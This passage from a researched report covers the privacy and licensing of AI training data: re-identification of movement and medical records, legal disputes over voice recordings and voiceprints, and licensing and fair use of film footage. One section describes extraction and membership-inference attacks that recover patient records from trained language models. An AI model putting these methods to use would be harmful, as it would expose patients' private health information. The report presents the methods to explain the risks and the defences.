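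As with voices, the attacker needs a labelled sample of each person's movement. Few factory workers have one online today, but a company that records the same workers for two customers could create one. First-person video carries a similar risk, even though the camera points away from the wearer. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) describes methods that identify wearers from how they move their heads and hands, though the data sets for testing such methods have few participants.

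### What a trained model can leak

An attacker needs a copy of a record to re-identify it, but a trained model can reveal records to people who never had a copy, such as chatbot users. A model usually learns general patterns from its training data, but it can also memorise a passage, especially one that appears many times. Someone who types the start of a memorised note may get the rest.

Researchers have two ways to test whether a model leaks information about its training data. In an extraction test, they prompt the model and check whether it produces text from that data. In a membership test, they start with a record and try to determine whether the model was trained on it, for instance by comparing how well this model and a similar one predict the record. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of HIV patients, knowing that someone's record was in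 the training data reveals their diagnosis.

The best-known tests on health models are several years old and gave mixed results. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman and colleagues (2021) inserted invented names into hospital notes, trained a language model on them and tried to recover which patient had which condition. Simple methods recovered nothing meaningful. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) had more success identifying whether a note had been in the training data. Their attack scored a training note above a note from elsewhere about 90% of the time, compared with 66% for earlier methods. Both studies used small models that fill in missing words, so they don't show whether a current chatbot would reproduce a patient's record.

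If the developer trained on de-identified records, a leaked record has no name on it, so the attacker still has to re-identify it. A licence that forbids re-identification binds the developer but not the chatbot's users. A model can also help attackers with data it never trained on. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* examines a model that gives a scan and its written report similar numerical descriptions. Someone who obtained scans and reports separately could use such a model to match them without any tokens.

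### Defences and their costs

Disguising a voice can destroy its medical value, because a tremor or a slur may be the symptom the developer wants a model to detect. "I can't change the voice because… then it's not useful," an interviewee from one start-up says in *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*. Voice prints are on the Safe Harbor list, so a hospital that wants to license undisguised speech will probably need Expert Determination. Biometric privacy suits are a separate legal risk.

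Blurring faces in video is cheap, but it removes the expressions that many developers want and leaves clothing, body shape and gait visible. All of these can identify a person, according to a different paper also called *MIRAGE* (2026), on smart glasses. Replacing the whole body with an artificial one hides more, but the replacement has to keep the original movement for the footage to be useful in training robots. Software can also alter the movement. The *MIRAGE* paper on motion data reports that its method makes people harder to identify but offers no formal guarantee.

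Secure data environments leave the data intact and restrict who can use it. Ford and colleagues compare them to a reference library, where approved researchers work with the records on the holder's computers and cannot take copies. Staff check results before releasing them and can stop researchers from bringing in other data to match against the records. Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that de-identification misses something, the chance that an attacker recognises it and the chance that the attacker gets in. They conclude that the overall risk is close to zero.

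The estimate covers missed identifiers but not patients whose medical history is unique, and it depends heavily on the controls over access. A broker that sends developers a copy of the data gives up those controls. One of Ford's co-authors also works for Akrivia Health, a company that runs an environment with such controls. The main drawback for developers is that most of these environments have far too little computing power to train a large model. The finished model also has to leave the environment, and staff can't read through its billions of numbers to check for memorised records.

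Federated training sends the model to each hospital, so the records never leave. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's numbers, which a central computer averages before starting the next round. But the averaged model can still memorise records, and the changes each hospital sends can reveal information about its patients. Every hospital also needs suitable hardware and data in the same format.

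Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one person's data should barely change the likely result of training. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data, M the training method and S any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

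The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, including a patient can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which guarantees very little. A developer can usually enforce such a limit by capping how far each example can change the model and adding random noise to the changes.

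The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare diseases, because the method prevents the model from learning much from any small group of patients. A developer who has paid extra for rare cases will lose some of their benefit. The guarantee can also be weaker than it looks if the developer applies it to each note instead of each patient. For a patient with 50 notes, an ε of 0.1 per note can add up to 5, which raises the limit from 1.1 times to about 148 times. Differential privacy in training limits only what someone can learn about patients from the model, so anyone who has the original files can still try to re-identify the patients in them.

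Data holders can share synthetic records instead of the originals. A model trained on real patients' records writes new ones for patients who don't exist. It may still reproduce a real record it has memorised, and it may get rare conditions wrong. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, add differential privacy to the training of the model that writes the synthetic notes. In *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), a report for the US health department, NORC recommends holding synthetic data to the same ethical principles as real data.

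### Why so few attacks are known

Defenders of de-identification reply that these attacks hardly ever happen outside research. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, most targeting data that didn't meet existing standards. The one attack on data that did meet them re-identified about one patient in 7,700 (0.013%). They also cite a US study of breaches between 2019 and 2021 that exposed more than 90 million health records. The researchers found no case of a patient being re-identified or harmed.

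The review is good evidence that the standards remove the easiest targets. It is a weaker guide to current risks, because it dates from 2011 and none of the six attacks involved doctors' notes. The breach study is even less informative about de-identification, because most of the exposed records came from hospitals' internal servers or leaked emails, and any that still had names on them didn't need to be re-identified.

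Published cases also come mostly from researchers, who have a reason to report their success. An insurer or an abusive former partner who found someone's record would keep quiet, and the patient might never learn why their insurance became more expensive. The lack of known cases therefore makes widespread re-identification unlikely, but it is weak evidence about attacks on individuals. Attacks are also getting easier, so the past record is even less reassuring.

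A holder can get better evidence by attacking its own data before licensing it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a test in which a language model plays the attacker and produces a shortlist of possible patients for each note. The method sets the length of the shortlist so that it includes the right patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If a shortlist has only three names, the holder can remove more details or withhold the note. The results depend on how capable the simulated attacker is, so a holder would have to repeat the test as models improve, but it couldn't recall copies that developers already have.

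## Whose consent does a voice recording need?

A phone call usually has two data subjects, and US federal law generally lets either of them record it without telling the other. But permission to record a call, permission to sell the recording and permission to build an artificial voice from it are separate. Many disputes over speech data arise when a company has one of these permissions and acts as if it had another.

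### What developers want from speech

Which recordings work best depends on what the developer is building. A system that reads text aloud learns well from long, clean recordings of one person, such as an audiobook narrator in a studio. A system that transcribes speech needs recordings of many speakers with different accents, including recordings with poor phone lines and background noise. One that holds a conversation needs examples of people taking turns, interrupting each other and saying "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking.

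Recordings of conversations are more useful for training when each speaker has a separate channel. If both voices are on one track, they blend whenever people talk at once, which makes it hard for software to identify who said what. With separate tracks, a model can learn which pauses are cues to reply.

Developers can pay actors to record in a studio or ordinary people to talk to each other. Call centres have recordings of real conversations, and broadcasters have years of recorded interviews. Companies such as Protege and Shaip offer some of this material.

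The amount of speech used to train voice models varies a lot. Apple's Personal Voice lets people make an artificial version of their own voice, and Apple trained the underlying model on about 300 hours of speech from 1,000 people. Voice professionals suing Apple argue in Loevy & Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) that the company's other voices must have needed far more. Loevy & Loevy's *Microsoft BIPA Complaint* (2026) uses Microsoft's published research to put that company's training collections at hundreds of thousands of hours.

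### Neon, an app that buys phone calls

Neon, an app that records its users' phone calls and sells the recordings to AI companies, advertised what it would pay, unlike most buyers of data. When it launched in September 2025, it paid 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users and 15 cents for calls with anyone else, according to Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return*. Neon capped payments at $30 a day, or 100 minutes of calls to other users or 200 minutes of other calls.

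Neon says it records both people only if both use the app, according to iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls*. This may explain the two rates. If two people each talk for half of an hour-long call, a one-sided recording contains 30 minutes of speech for $9, and a two-sided recording contains 60 minutes for $18. Either way, Neon pays $18 per hour of speech, assuming it pays only one of the two users. The two-sided recording should be worth more to a developer, though, because it shows how people respond to each other.

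These are the speakers' earnings, and Neon presumably charges developers more.

Neon rose from 476th place on 18 September to second in Apple's US social networking chart the following Wednesday, according to Dexerto's *Top social media app lets you sell your phone calls*. Within days, TechCrunch reporters inspected the traffic between the app and its servers and found that any logged-in user could obtain other users' recordings and transcripts, according to CyberInsider. Such a user could also see both parties' phone numbers, the time and length of each call, and how much it had earned. The servers checked that a request came from a Neon user, but not that the recording belonged to that user.

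Neon took the app offline and sent users an email that promised "extra layers of security" but did not mention the leak. Its founder, Alex Kiam, later admitted that the company had not done penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Neon brought in outside experts, relaunched in early November 2025 and had raised $25 million by March 2026, as Aiello reported in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (2026). Kiam says the app soon climbed to third place in the App Store despite the leak.

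### Permission to record, to sell and to imitate

Neon users give permission to record by making calls through the app. The app's terms also let Neon sell the data for "developing, training, testing, and improving machine learning models", according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). The licence is irrevocable, so users have no right under it to take their recordings back.

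It is much less clear whether users give permission to make a model of their voice. Neon's terms at launch allowed it to create "derivative works" from recordings and to pass its rights on to others. A lawyer could argue that an artificial voice is a derivative work. But Neon describes the purpose as helping AI systems "understand diverse, real-world speech", and someone who agreed to that would probably not expect to hear their voice reading advertisements. Neon says it removes names and phone numbers, but this doesn't prevent cloning, because a cloning system copies the voice itself.

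Audiobook narrators discovered a similar gap in 2023. They had recorded books for sale through a distributor, Findaway Voices, whose contract also let Apple use the files to train AI models. According to Loevy & Loevy, narrators complained that nobody had told them. After the actors' union SAG-AFTRA intervened, Apple agreed to stop using the files for machine learning, including those it already had. It has not said publicly which files it used, or whether its artificial narrators still depend on them. The dispute is directly relevant to brokers because it concerned a licence that a data holder had granted.

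Courts have started to consider imitation separately. Jason Isbell and other musicians are suing Suno, an AI music company, under the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, image and voice. They object that a user can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist (The Tokyo Ticker, *Your voice is not a genre*, 2026). In November 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, and 16 more artists joined it (Houghton, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, 2026). A month earlier, a California judge let David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, pursue claims against Google over an AI voice in its NotebookLM software (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether the companies did anything wrong.

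### What a person without the app agreed to

Someone who answers a Neon user's call without having installed the app has not agreed to any of this, and the law may not require their consent. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording if one party to the conversation consents, and the caller counts as a party. One party's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes both rules and the federal exception.

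The privacy lawyer Jennifer Daniels told TechCrunch that recording only the Neon user's side is "aimed at avoiding wiretap laws" (the article appears in BusinessGhana as *Neon the No 2 social app on the Apple App Store*). Another lawyer, Peter Jackson, suspected that Neon might record whole calls and merely delete the other person's words from the transcript. The leak did not settle the question, because the exposed audio contained only Neon users' voices but CyberInsider describes the transcripts as full conversations. If the transcripts included the other person's words, Neon's software must have processed that person's speech even if it didn't keep the sound.

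Even a recording that captures only one side of a call can expose the other person. If a son says "So the biopsy was positive, Mum? When does the chemo start?", a listener learns his mother's diagnosis without hearing her voice. The leak also exposed the phone numbers of both people on a call. According to Aiello, TechCrunch also saw transcripts that seemed to come from secret recordings of in-person conversations, and the people in those had even less chance to object.

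One-party consent is a reasonable basis for a tenant to record her landlord's promises, but a much weaker one for selling the landlord's half of the call.

### Recorded orders, meetings and medical visits

A related difficulty for businesses is how much they must tell people before consent counts. A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant is suing SoundHound, an AI company, under California law. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but alleges that nobody told her she was speaking to SoundHound's software or that the company would keep information from the call to improve its models. Bleicher and Landis explain that one of her claims depends on treating SoundHound as a third party with its own purposes, not just as the restaurant's tool. As evidence, her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company discloses that it uses conversations to improve its services.

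If she wins, a standard recording notice may not cover AI training in California. That would be a problem for any call centre that wants to license ten years of calls, because the callers heard the notice long before anyone planned to train AI on the recordings.

Meeting software can record people who get no notice. Granola takes sound directly from its customer's microphone and speakers, so other participants see no extra attendee. The plaintiff in a suit against the company alleges that it markets this as an advantage, and that on some subscriptions it uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, a choice the other participants don't have. Granola offers ways to notify them, but the customer has to switch these on. The plaintiff argues that the recording breaks California law, and that the customer's consent therefore doesn't satisfy federal law. According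 to Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, another company, Otter.ai, faces claims that it trained its transcription tool on users' conversations.

In July 2026 a judge dismissed a complaint about Google's use of its Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how it had harmed them. They have since amended the complaint.

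Doctors increasingly use "ambient scribes", software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note. Patients have sued providers, including Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that they recorded visits this way without proper consent, according to *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson. Maine now requires mental health professionals to get consent before using ambient scribes. Most software contracts make the provider responsible for getting consent, so a vendor that later wants to train on the recordings depends on what each clinic told its patients.

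### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

Illinois requires another kind of consent under its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers fingerprints, scans of the hand or face, and voiceprints. Before a company collects or buys a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, by Kaamel, a firm that sells compliance services, points out that the act never defines "voiceprint".

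The act prohibits companies from selling biometric data. Under its definition, a broker could license a recording of an Illinois resident but not her voiceprint.

A voiceprint is a set of measurements, taken from a voice recording, that can distinguish one speaker from another. Software typically turns a clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two clips of the same person give similar lists even when the words differ.

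The clearest cases involve companies that used voices to check people's identity. Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle a claim that it had done this to 330 warehouse workers without permission, according to Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*. That is about $900 per worker before any legal fees. In a 2022 case about McDonald's drive-through assistant, the judge let the case continue. The judge reasoned that pitch, accent or volume alone can't identify anyone, but the plaintiff alleged that the system combined such measurements to recognise repeat customers. McDonald's maintained that the software only interpreted what people said.

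Another judge read the act broadly in May 2026, in a suit by an Illinois woman who had used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. The judge replied that the act "applies if it could" identify her, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. The woman had presented evidence that Meta's systems could link recordings to accounts, so the judge refused to end the case. The judge also declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

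On this view, a developer could make voiceprints without intending to. Software that separates two speakers on a single track often computes an embedding for each stretch of speech and groups the similar ones. Recordings with each speaker on a separate channel don't need that step. It remains unsettled whether an embedding with no name attached would count as a voiceprint.

The use of ordinary customer calls is already in dispute. In August 2026, customers accused Walmart of making voiceprints from their calls without consent (Kimery, *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*, 2026). Plaintiffs in a suit the following month made a similar accusation about people in Zoom meetings (Richards, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*, 2026).

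### The suits against nine technology companies

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They allege that the companies extracted voiceprints from their publicly available recordings to train voice models, without notifying them or getting a written release.

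By August the companies were contesting the claims. Google argues that finding a recording on the internet doesn't show that Google trained on it, and that a natural-sounding product doesn't show that Google made voiceprints of anyone. It adds that the plaintiffs don't allege that people would recognise the plaintiffs' voices in its artificial ones. Apple's lawyers say the plaintiffs have no facts showing that Apple used their recordings, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026). Meta calls the claim incorrect and says it tells people how it uses their data.

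The companies' point about missing evidence is strong. The plaintiffs allege "on information and belief" that Apple used their recordings, which means they think so but can't yet prove it. They argue that Apple would advertise properly licensed voice data if it had any, but that inference is weak because a company may keep its sources secret for competitive reasons. But only the companies have the records. If judges require proof before the plaintiffs can see those records, secrecy will protect developers even if they used the recordings.

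It is harder to predict how judges will rule on the voiceprint claim. In its research on Personal Voice, Apple described giving the model a label for each speaker during training. A model trained this way can learn a separate description of each voice, which comes close to a voiceprint. But the speakers in that research were volunteers who had read public-domain books aloud, and nothing shows that Apple treated the plaintiffs' recordings the same way. Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026) quotes Nvidia's description of a model that preserves a speaker's "unique voice audio signature". The phrase seems to refer to imitating a sample that a user supplies, so it is weak evidence that the model stores the voices it learned from.

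BIPA allows $1,000 in damages for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs say Apple used recordings made in Illinois of hundreds of thousands of people. If there were 200,000 people, one negligent violation each would cost Apple $200 million. The plaintiffs seek separate damages under five parts of the act, which at the higher rate would come to $25,000 a person, or $5 billion for the same 200,000 people. They also want Apple to destroy its voice models or retrain them without the recordings.

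In August, the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all. The allegations were still unproven on 20 October, according to Yelovets in *When a voice becomes data*.

These suits mainly concern recordings that developers allegedly collected themselves, apart from the Findaway licence, which the plaintiffs cite against Apple. The Walmart, Zoom, SoundHound and Granola cases are also about collecting speech, and the plaintiffs in them do not accuse any broker of selling recordings for AI training. A ruling could still affect brokers' customers, because BIPA applies to buying voiceprints as well as making them. If training on a voice counts as collecting a voiceprint, a developer would need a written release from every Illinois speaker in an archive it licensed, and few broadcasters or call centres are likely to have those for old recordings. If Google's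 argument prevails, the developer would not need releases under BIPA, but would still have to consider wiretap law and the right of publicity.

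## What does a licence for film and video footage cover?

A training licence usually lets a developer copy the footage and train models on it for a limited period. It often excludes the songs on the soundtrack and forbids the developer to imitate the people on screen, because the producer granting the licence rarely controls those rights.

### Who supplies the footage

Troveo gathers footage from individual creators, much of it never published. Jared Brick, who films business leaders talking to camera, gave the company thousands of hours he had accumulated on his hard drives over 13 years. According to Brick House Media's *Time to 'Check Your Assets'*, he had licensed 900 hours of it at roughly 80 to 90 cents a minute, which comes to between $43,200 and $48,600.

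YouTube also has a setting that lets creators tell AI companies they are open to licensing their videos, but it doesn't guarantee payment. The talent manager Reed Duchscher told Jones that he had raised it with about 50 creators and managers and none was interested. He has negotiated about five Troveo deals, though, worth "tens of thousands of dollars" each. Some creators refuse on principle to license their videos. Miranda Webster, who films hiking and camping trips, said the money would not be worth the possible fallout.

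Studios, broadcasters and sports leagues tend to license whole archives through a broker such as Protege Media, the film and television arm of Protege. Kidscreen's *Decoding the opportunity for selling content to AI firms* reports that Dave Davis, who runs Protege Media, joined when Protege bought his data company, Calliope Networks. FanTrust's *Turning Archives into Assets* quotes him at a 2025 trade fair as speaking of "hundreds of media partners, millions in royalties". Luminate put the number of partners at over 100 that December. Barmack's *Call My Agent* describes a broker, apparently Protege, that paid studios no royalties in 2024 and eight figures in 2025. If the total was near $10 million and over 100 partners shared it, they averaged less than $100,000 each, which is a small sum for a studio.

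Licensing income can matter a great deal to a smaller company. CuriosityStream, a documentary streaming service that was nearly delisted from the Nasdaq stock exchange a few years ago, earned $11.7 million of its $20.7 million revenue from licensing in the third quarter of 2026 (CuriosityStream, 2026). More than $7 million of the licensing revenue was cash, nearly all of it directly from AI developers, according to *What CuriosityStream (CURI) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Byerly, 2026). The rest came from swapping programmes with other companies. CuriosityStream is a broker as well as a data holder, because it controls the rights to about 3.4 million hours but much of this belongs to partners, who sometimes receive half of a deal or more.

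### What an hour sells for

In January 2025, AI companies were paying $1 to $4 a minute for creators' unpublished video, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times. At those rates, a thousand-hour archive would bring $60,000 to $240,000. Most footage sold for $1 to $2 a minute, so a typical archive of that size would bring $60,000 to $120,000.

Two months later, Italy Meets Hollywood's *How Creators Are Licensing Their Content to Train AI* (2025) reported rates of up to $6 for professional or niche material. Around the end of that year, a consultant advised news stations to ask for $20 to $30 an hour after the intermediary's cut, according to Streaming Media's *Litigating and Monetising Content Licensing to LLMs*. The highest figure is $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, which is how Sinima, a new hosting platform that lets creators keep 85% of licence fees, values eligible footage, according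 to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026).

| Date | Footage | Per minute | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Most unused creator footage | $1 to $2 | $60,000 to $120,000 |
| January 2025 | 4K, drone or 3D animation | up to $4 | up to $240,000 |
| March 2025 | Professional or niche | up to $6 | up to $360,000 |
| October 2025 | Peter Hollens's singing videos | about $0.55 | $33,000 |
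| Around the end of 2025 | News stations (advised rate) | $0.33 to $0.50 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| October 2026 | Sinima's own valuation | $67 to $125 | $4 million to $7.5 million |

These rows don't all measure the same thing. Bloomberg reported what developers paid, while the figures for Hollens and the news stations are what the seller receives. Sinima's figure is a valuation, not a record of sales. Even its lower end is nearly 17 times the top price in Bloomberg's report, so a film-maker would be unwise to budget on it. For CuriosityStream, dividing $7 million by 3.4 million hours gives about $2 an hour for the quarter, but that isn't a price, because developers may have licensed only part of the library and several may have paid for the same programmes. There is too little public evidence from 2026 to show whether rates have gone up.

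The factors that make one archive worth more than another are clearer. The first is size. Brian McNeill of Stringr, a marketplace for news video, told Streaming Media that developers seem to want at least 100,000 minutes, or nearly 1,700 hours. Few individuals have that much, which is one reason creators need a firm like Troveo to pool their footage. Developers also value raw footage, because it is continuous and closer to what a camera would record in real life. Davis told Luminate that developers increasingly want specific kinds of shot for the later stages of training, and footage "unpolluted by AI". They largely ignore how popular a programme was.

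Sellers disagree about which genres are in demand. Ryan Steelberg, who runs the licensing company Veritone, sees most interest in reality programmes and doubts that scripted scenes represent the real world accurately. CuriosityStream's chief executive said in November 2026 that scripted entertainment was among the content in high demand. Both could be right, since McNeill says what developers want changes every three to six months. At one point they wanted faces shot straight on, and later they wanted particular camera angles and lighting.

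### The rights in a single episode

Suppose a broadcaster wants to license an episode of a detective series. In one scene the detective questions a suspect in a bar while a pop song plays. The television behind them shows a news agency's footage of a fire, and people walk past the window.

| Part of the scene | Who usually controls it | Can the producer license it for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the crew shot | The producer | Yes, unless an earlier deal gave the rights away |
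| Film of the fire | The news agency | Only if the agency's licence allows it |
| The song | A music publisher and a record label | Rarely |
| The actors | The producer owns the footage, and the actors control much of the use of their likeness | The footage, usually, subject to their contracts, but not imitations of them |
| The passers-by | Themselves, where privacy or likeness law protects them | No |

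A song in a film or programme involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. The producer normally pays to use both in that production, but can't license the song to anyone else. Protege's contracts therefore restrict training on music that a film-maker licensed for a film. If the producer kept dialogue and music on separate tracks, Protege can enforce this itself by delivering only the dialogue.

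Actors' rights are more complicated. In the United States, an actor in a television series usually has no copyright in the finished performance and controls its use through her contract and the right of publicity. Old contracts are often ambiguous because many grant rights in all media "now known or hereafter devised" but were written without AI training in mind. Bedoya Huerta (2026), in *Trust in Archives Initiative*, told audiovisual archives that model-training rights now need explicit wording.

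The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated some of that wording for new productions. Its members ratified a four-year contract with studios and streaming services on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported that about 19% of eligible members voted. The contract covers digital replicas, which imitate a real actor, and synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters. Weintraub Tobin's *New SAG AFTRA Contract New AI Rules and Other Changes* (2026) lists consent, pay and notice among the contract's subjects.

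AI CERTs adds that studios must notify the union in writing before training public models on performances, and calls this "a practical veto". A producer would need to check the contract to confirm this. A duty to give notice is weaker than a veto, but it would still help actors, who can't bargain over a sale they don't know about.

Synthetic performers are a harder problem for the union than replicas. A model trained on thousands of actors can generate a convincing performer who resembles none of them. A clause against copying an actor's likeness would not prevent this, even if the synthetic performer were used in a role that the actor would otherwise have played.

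Passers-by have no contract with the producer. A producer can often film a public street without asking everyone in it, but owning the footage doesn't let the producer consent for them. If a developer's software measures their faces, Illinois's biometric law may require a written release from each of them, as it does for voiceprints. Blurring the faces before delivery reduces the problem but degrades the footage somewhat.

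Rights to sports footage are easier to clear than rights to scripted programmes, according to Steelberg, whose company represents the NCAA, the body that runs US college sport. Clearance concerns the seller's rights to the footage and doesn't mean the athletes chose to have it used to train AI models. Companies can also film people who have agreed in advance. Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe a 2023 series of data sets that the company vAIsual made with human models who had signed releases for the use of their biometric data.

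### Protective clauses and how to check them

Contracts with creators forbid developers to make digital copies of the creator, recreate specific scenes from the channel or use the footage in ways that could harm the creator's reputation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Google are buying YouTubers' unpublished videos*. Protege bars models from reproducing actors' faces or voices. The consultant who advised news stations recommended similar limits, plus the right to refuse particular buyers and a one-year term that a station could withdraw from.

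Developers first asked Protege for perpetual licences but settled for ones that let them train for a limited period and keep any model they trained in that time. If a station's contract worked the same way, withdrawing after a year would stop developers from training new models on its footage, but they could keep the models they had already trained.

The seller can check some of these promises by testing the finished model. A tester could describe the creator's appearance and usual setting, generate several thousand clips and search them for her face with recognition software. But finding no match is only weak evidence that the model can't reproduce her face. If the model produces her face in one clip out of every 100,000, a test of 10,000 random clips has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Prompts that name her or describe her closely would improve those odds.

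A positive result can be ambiguous too. Most creators who license unpublished footage also have public videos, so a developer could say that the model learned a creator's face from those. A scene is easier to trace. If a model recreates a shot that never appeared online, the licensed file is the most likely source. Because developers can dispute where the model learned something, sellers would do better with a clause that bans certain outputs, however the model learned them, than with one that only restricts the use of their files.

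Testing a model can't easily show whether its developer trained on the footage after the licence ended. To find out, an auditor would have to see records of which files went into each training run. A broker could also add a few distinctive clips, published nowhere else, to the delivery and test later models for signs of them. Sinima gives each file a digital fingerprint, which can help identify copies of the file, but a model trained on a video doesn't normally contain a copy to match.

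The ban on harming a creator's reputation is the hardest to enforce because it is vague. A hiking presenter might object to a model that makes advertisements for off-road vehicles, while the developer sees nothing harmful in them. A list of forbidden uses would be clearer. Outsiders can't tell how many contracts include such a list because, as Wolff and colleagues note, the terms of many AI licences are confidential.

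### Fair use and the incentive to pay

Scraping still supplies far more video than licensing does, according to Luminate. Developers in the United States defend it as fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

A developer that expects to win has little legal reason to buy footage it can download. Ignoring legal fees and the convenience of clean files, a licence pays for itself if

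licence fee < chance of losing in court × damages

Suppose a developer could license an archive of 1,000 hour-long programmes for $240,000. If it used the programmes without a licence and lost a copyright suit, damages of $3,000 a programme, about the rate per book in Anthropic's settlement with authors, would total $3 million. The licence would be worth buying if the developer thought it had more than an 8% chance of losing.

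Individual creators have less leverage. US law generally reserves preset damages for works registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement, and many creators never register their videos. Those creators would have to prove how much they lost or the developer gained from the copying, which is difficult for one video among millions.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. It upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a search tool for lawyers on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and Ross's use "minimally transformative at best",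 meaning that it added little new purpose to the original.

The ruling's most useful finding for data sellers, reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), is that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing", even without licences to outside companies. Film owners could make this argument more easily than Thomson Reuters, because they can point to actual sales through Troveo and Protege. Each new licence strengthens the evidence that a market exists, which may help to explain why AI companies, as Barmack puts it, "fear setting a price".

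Developers can reasonably reply that the argument is circular, because a copyright owner loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide.

The headline of Mills's article goes further than the ruling. Market harm is one factor among several, and the court emphasised that Ross's system, which found passages in existing court opinions, "cannot generate original expression". Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists two other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes were relatively uncreative, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind federal courts in California or New York.

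The developer of a model that generates new scenes has a better claim to a new purpose than the developer of a search tool. But copyright protects a drama more strongly than a headnote because a drama is much more creative, and generated clips may compete directly with stock footage. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about a generative model, a district judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed that decision. Disney and NBCUniversal's suit against the image generator Midjourney is closer to film, but Barmack reported in 2026 that it had no trial date.

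Rights holders and developers read the Ross ruling differently. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the ruling's reasoning also threatens generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Ross had told the court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reach soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

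Even if developers won every fair use case, they would still have to pay for raw and unpublished footage, because fair use can excuse copying but doesn't oblige Brick to hand over his hard drives. They might also face claims about how they obtained public videos. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for allegedly breaking their sites' terms and bypassing technical protections. A court could accept such a claim even if it considered the training itself fair use.

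If courts let developers train on lawfully obtained films without a licence, actors could lose more than studios, because many of the restrictions on imitating actors are licence terms. Developers would not have to accept Protege's clause about faces and voices, for example. Actors would still have the right of publicity, but it varies between states and may offer little protection against a synthetic performer who doesn't resemble a particular person. A ruling for the studios would preserve the clause but would not guarantee actors any money. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar argument about Europe, that training fees go to rights holders who are not necessarily the creators.

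## How is human movement recorded for robots, and on what terms?

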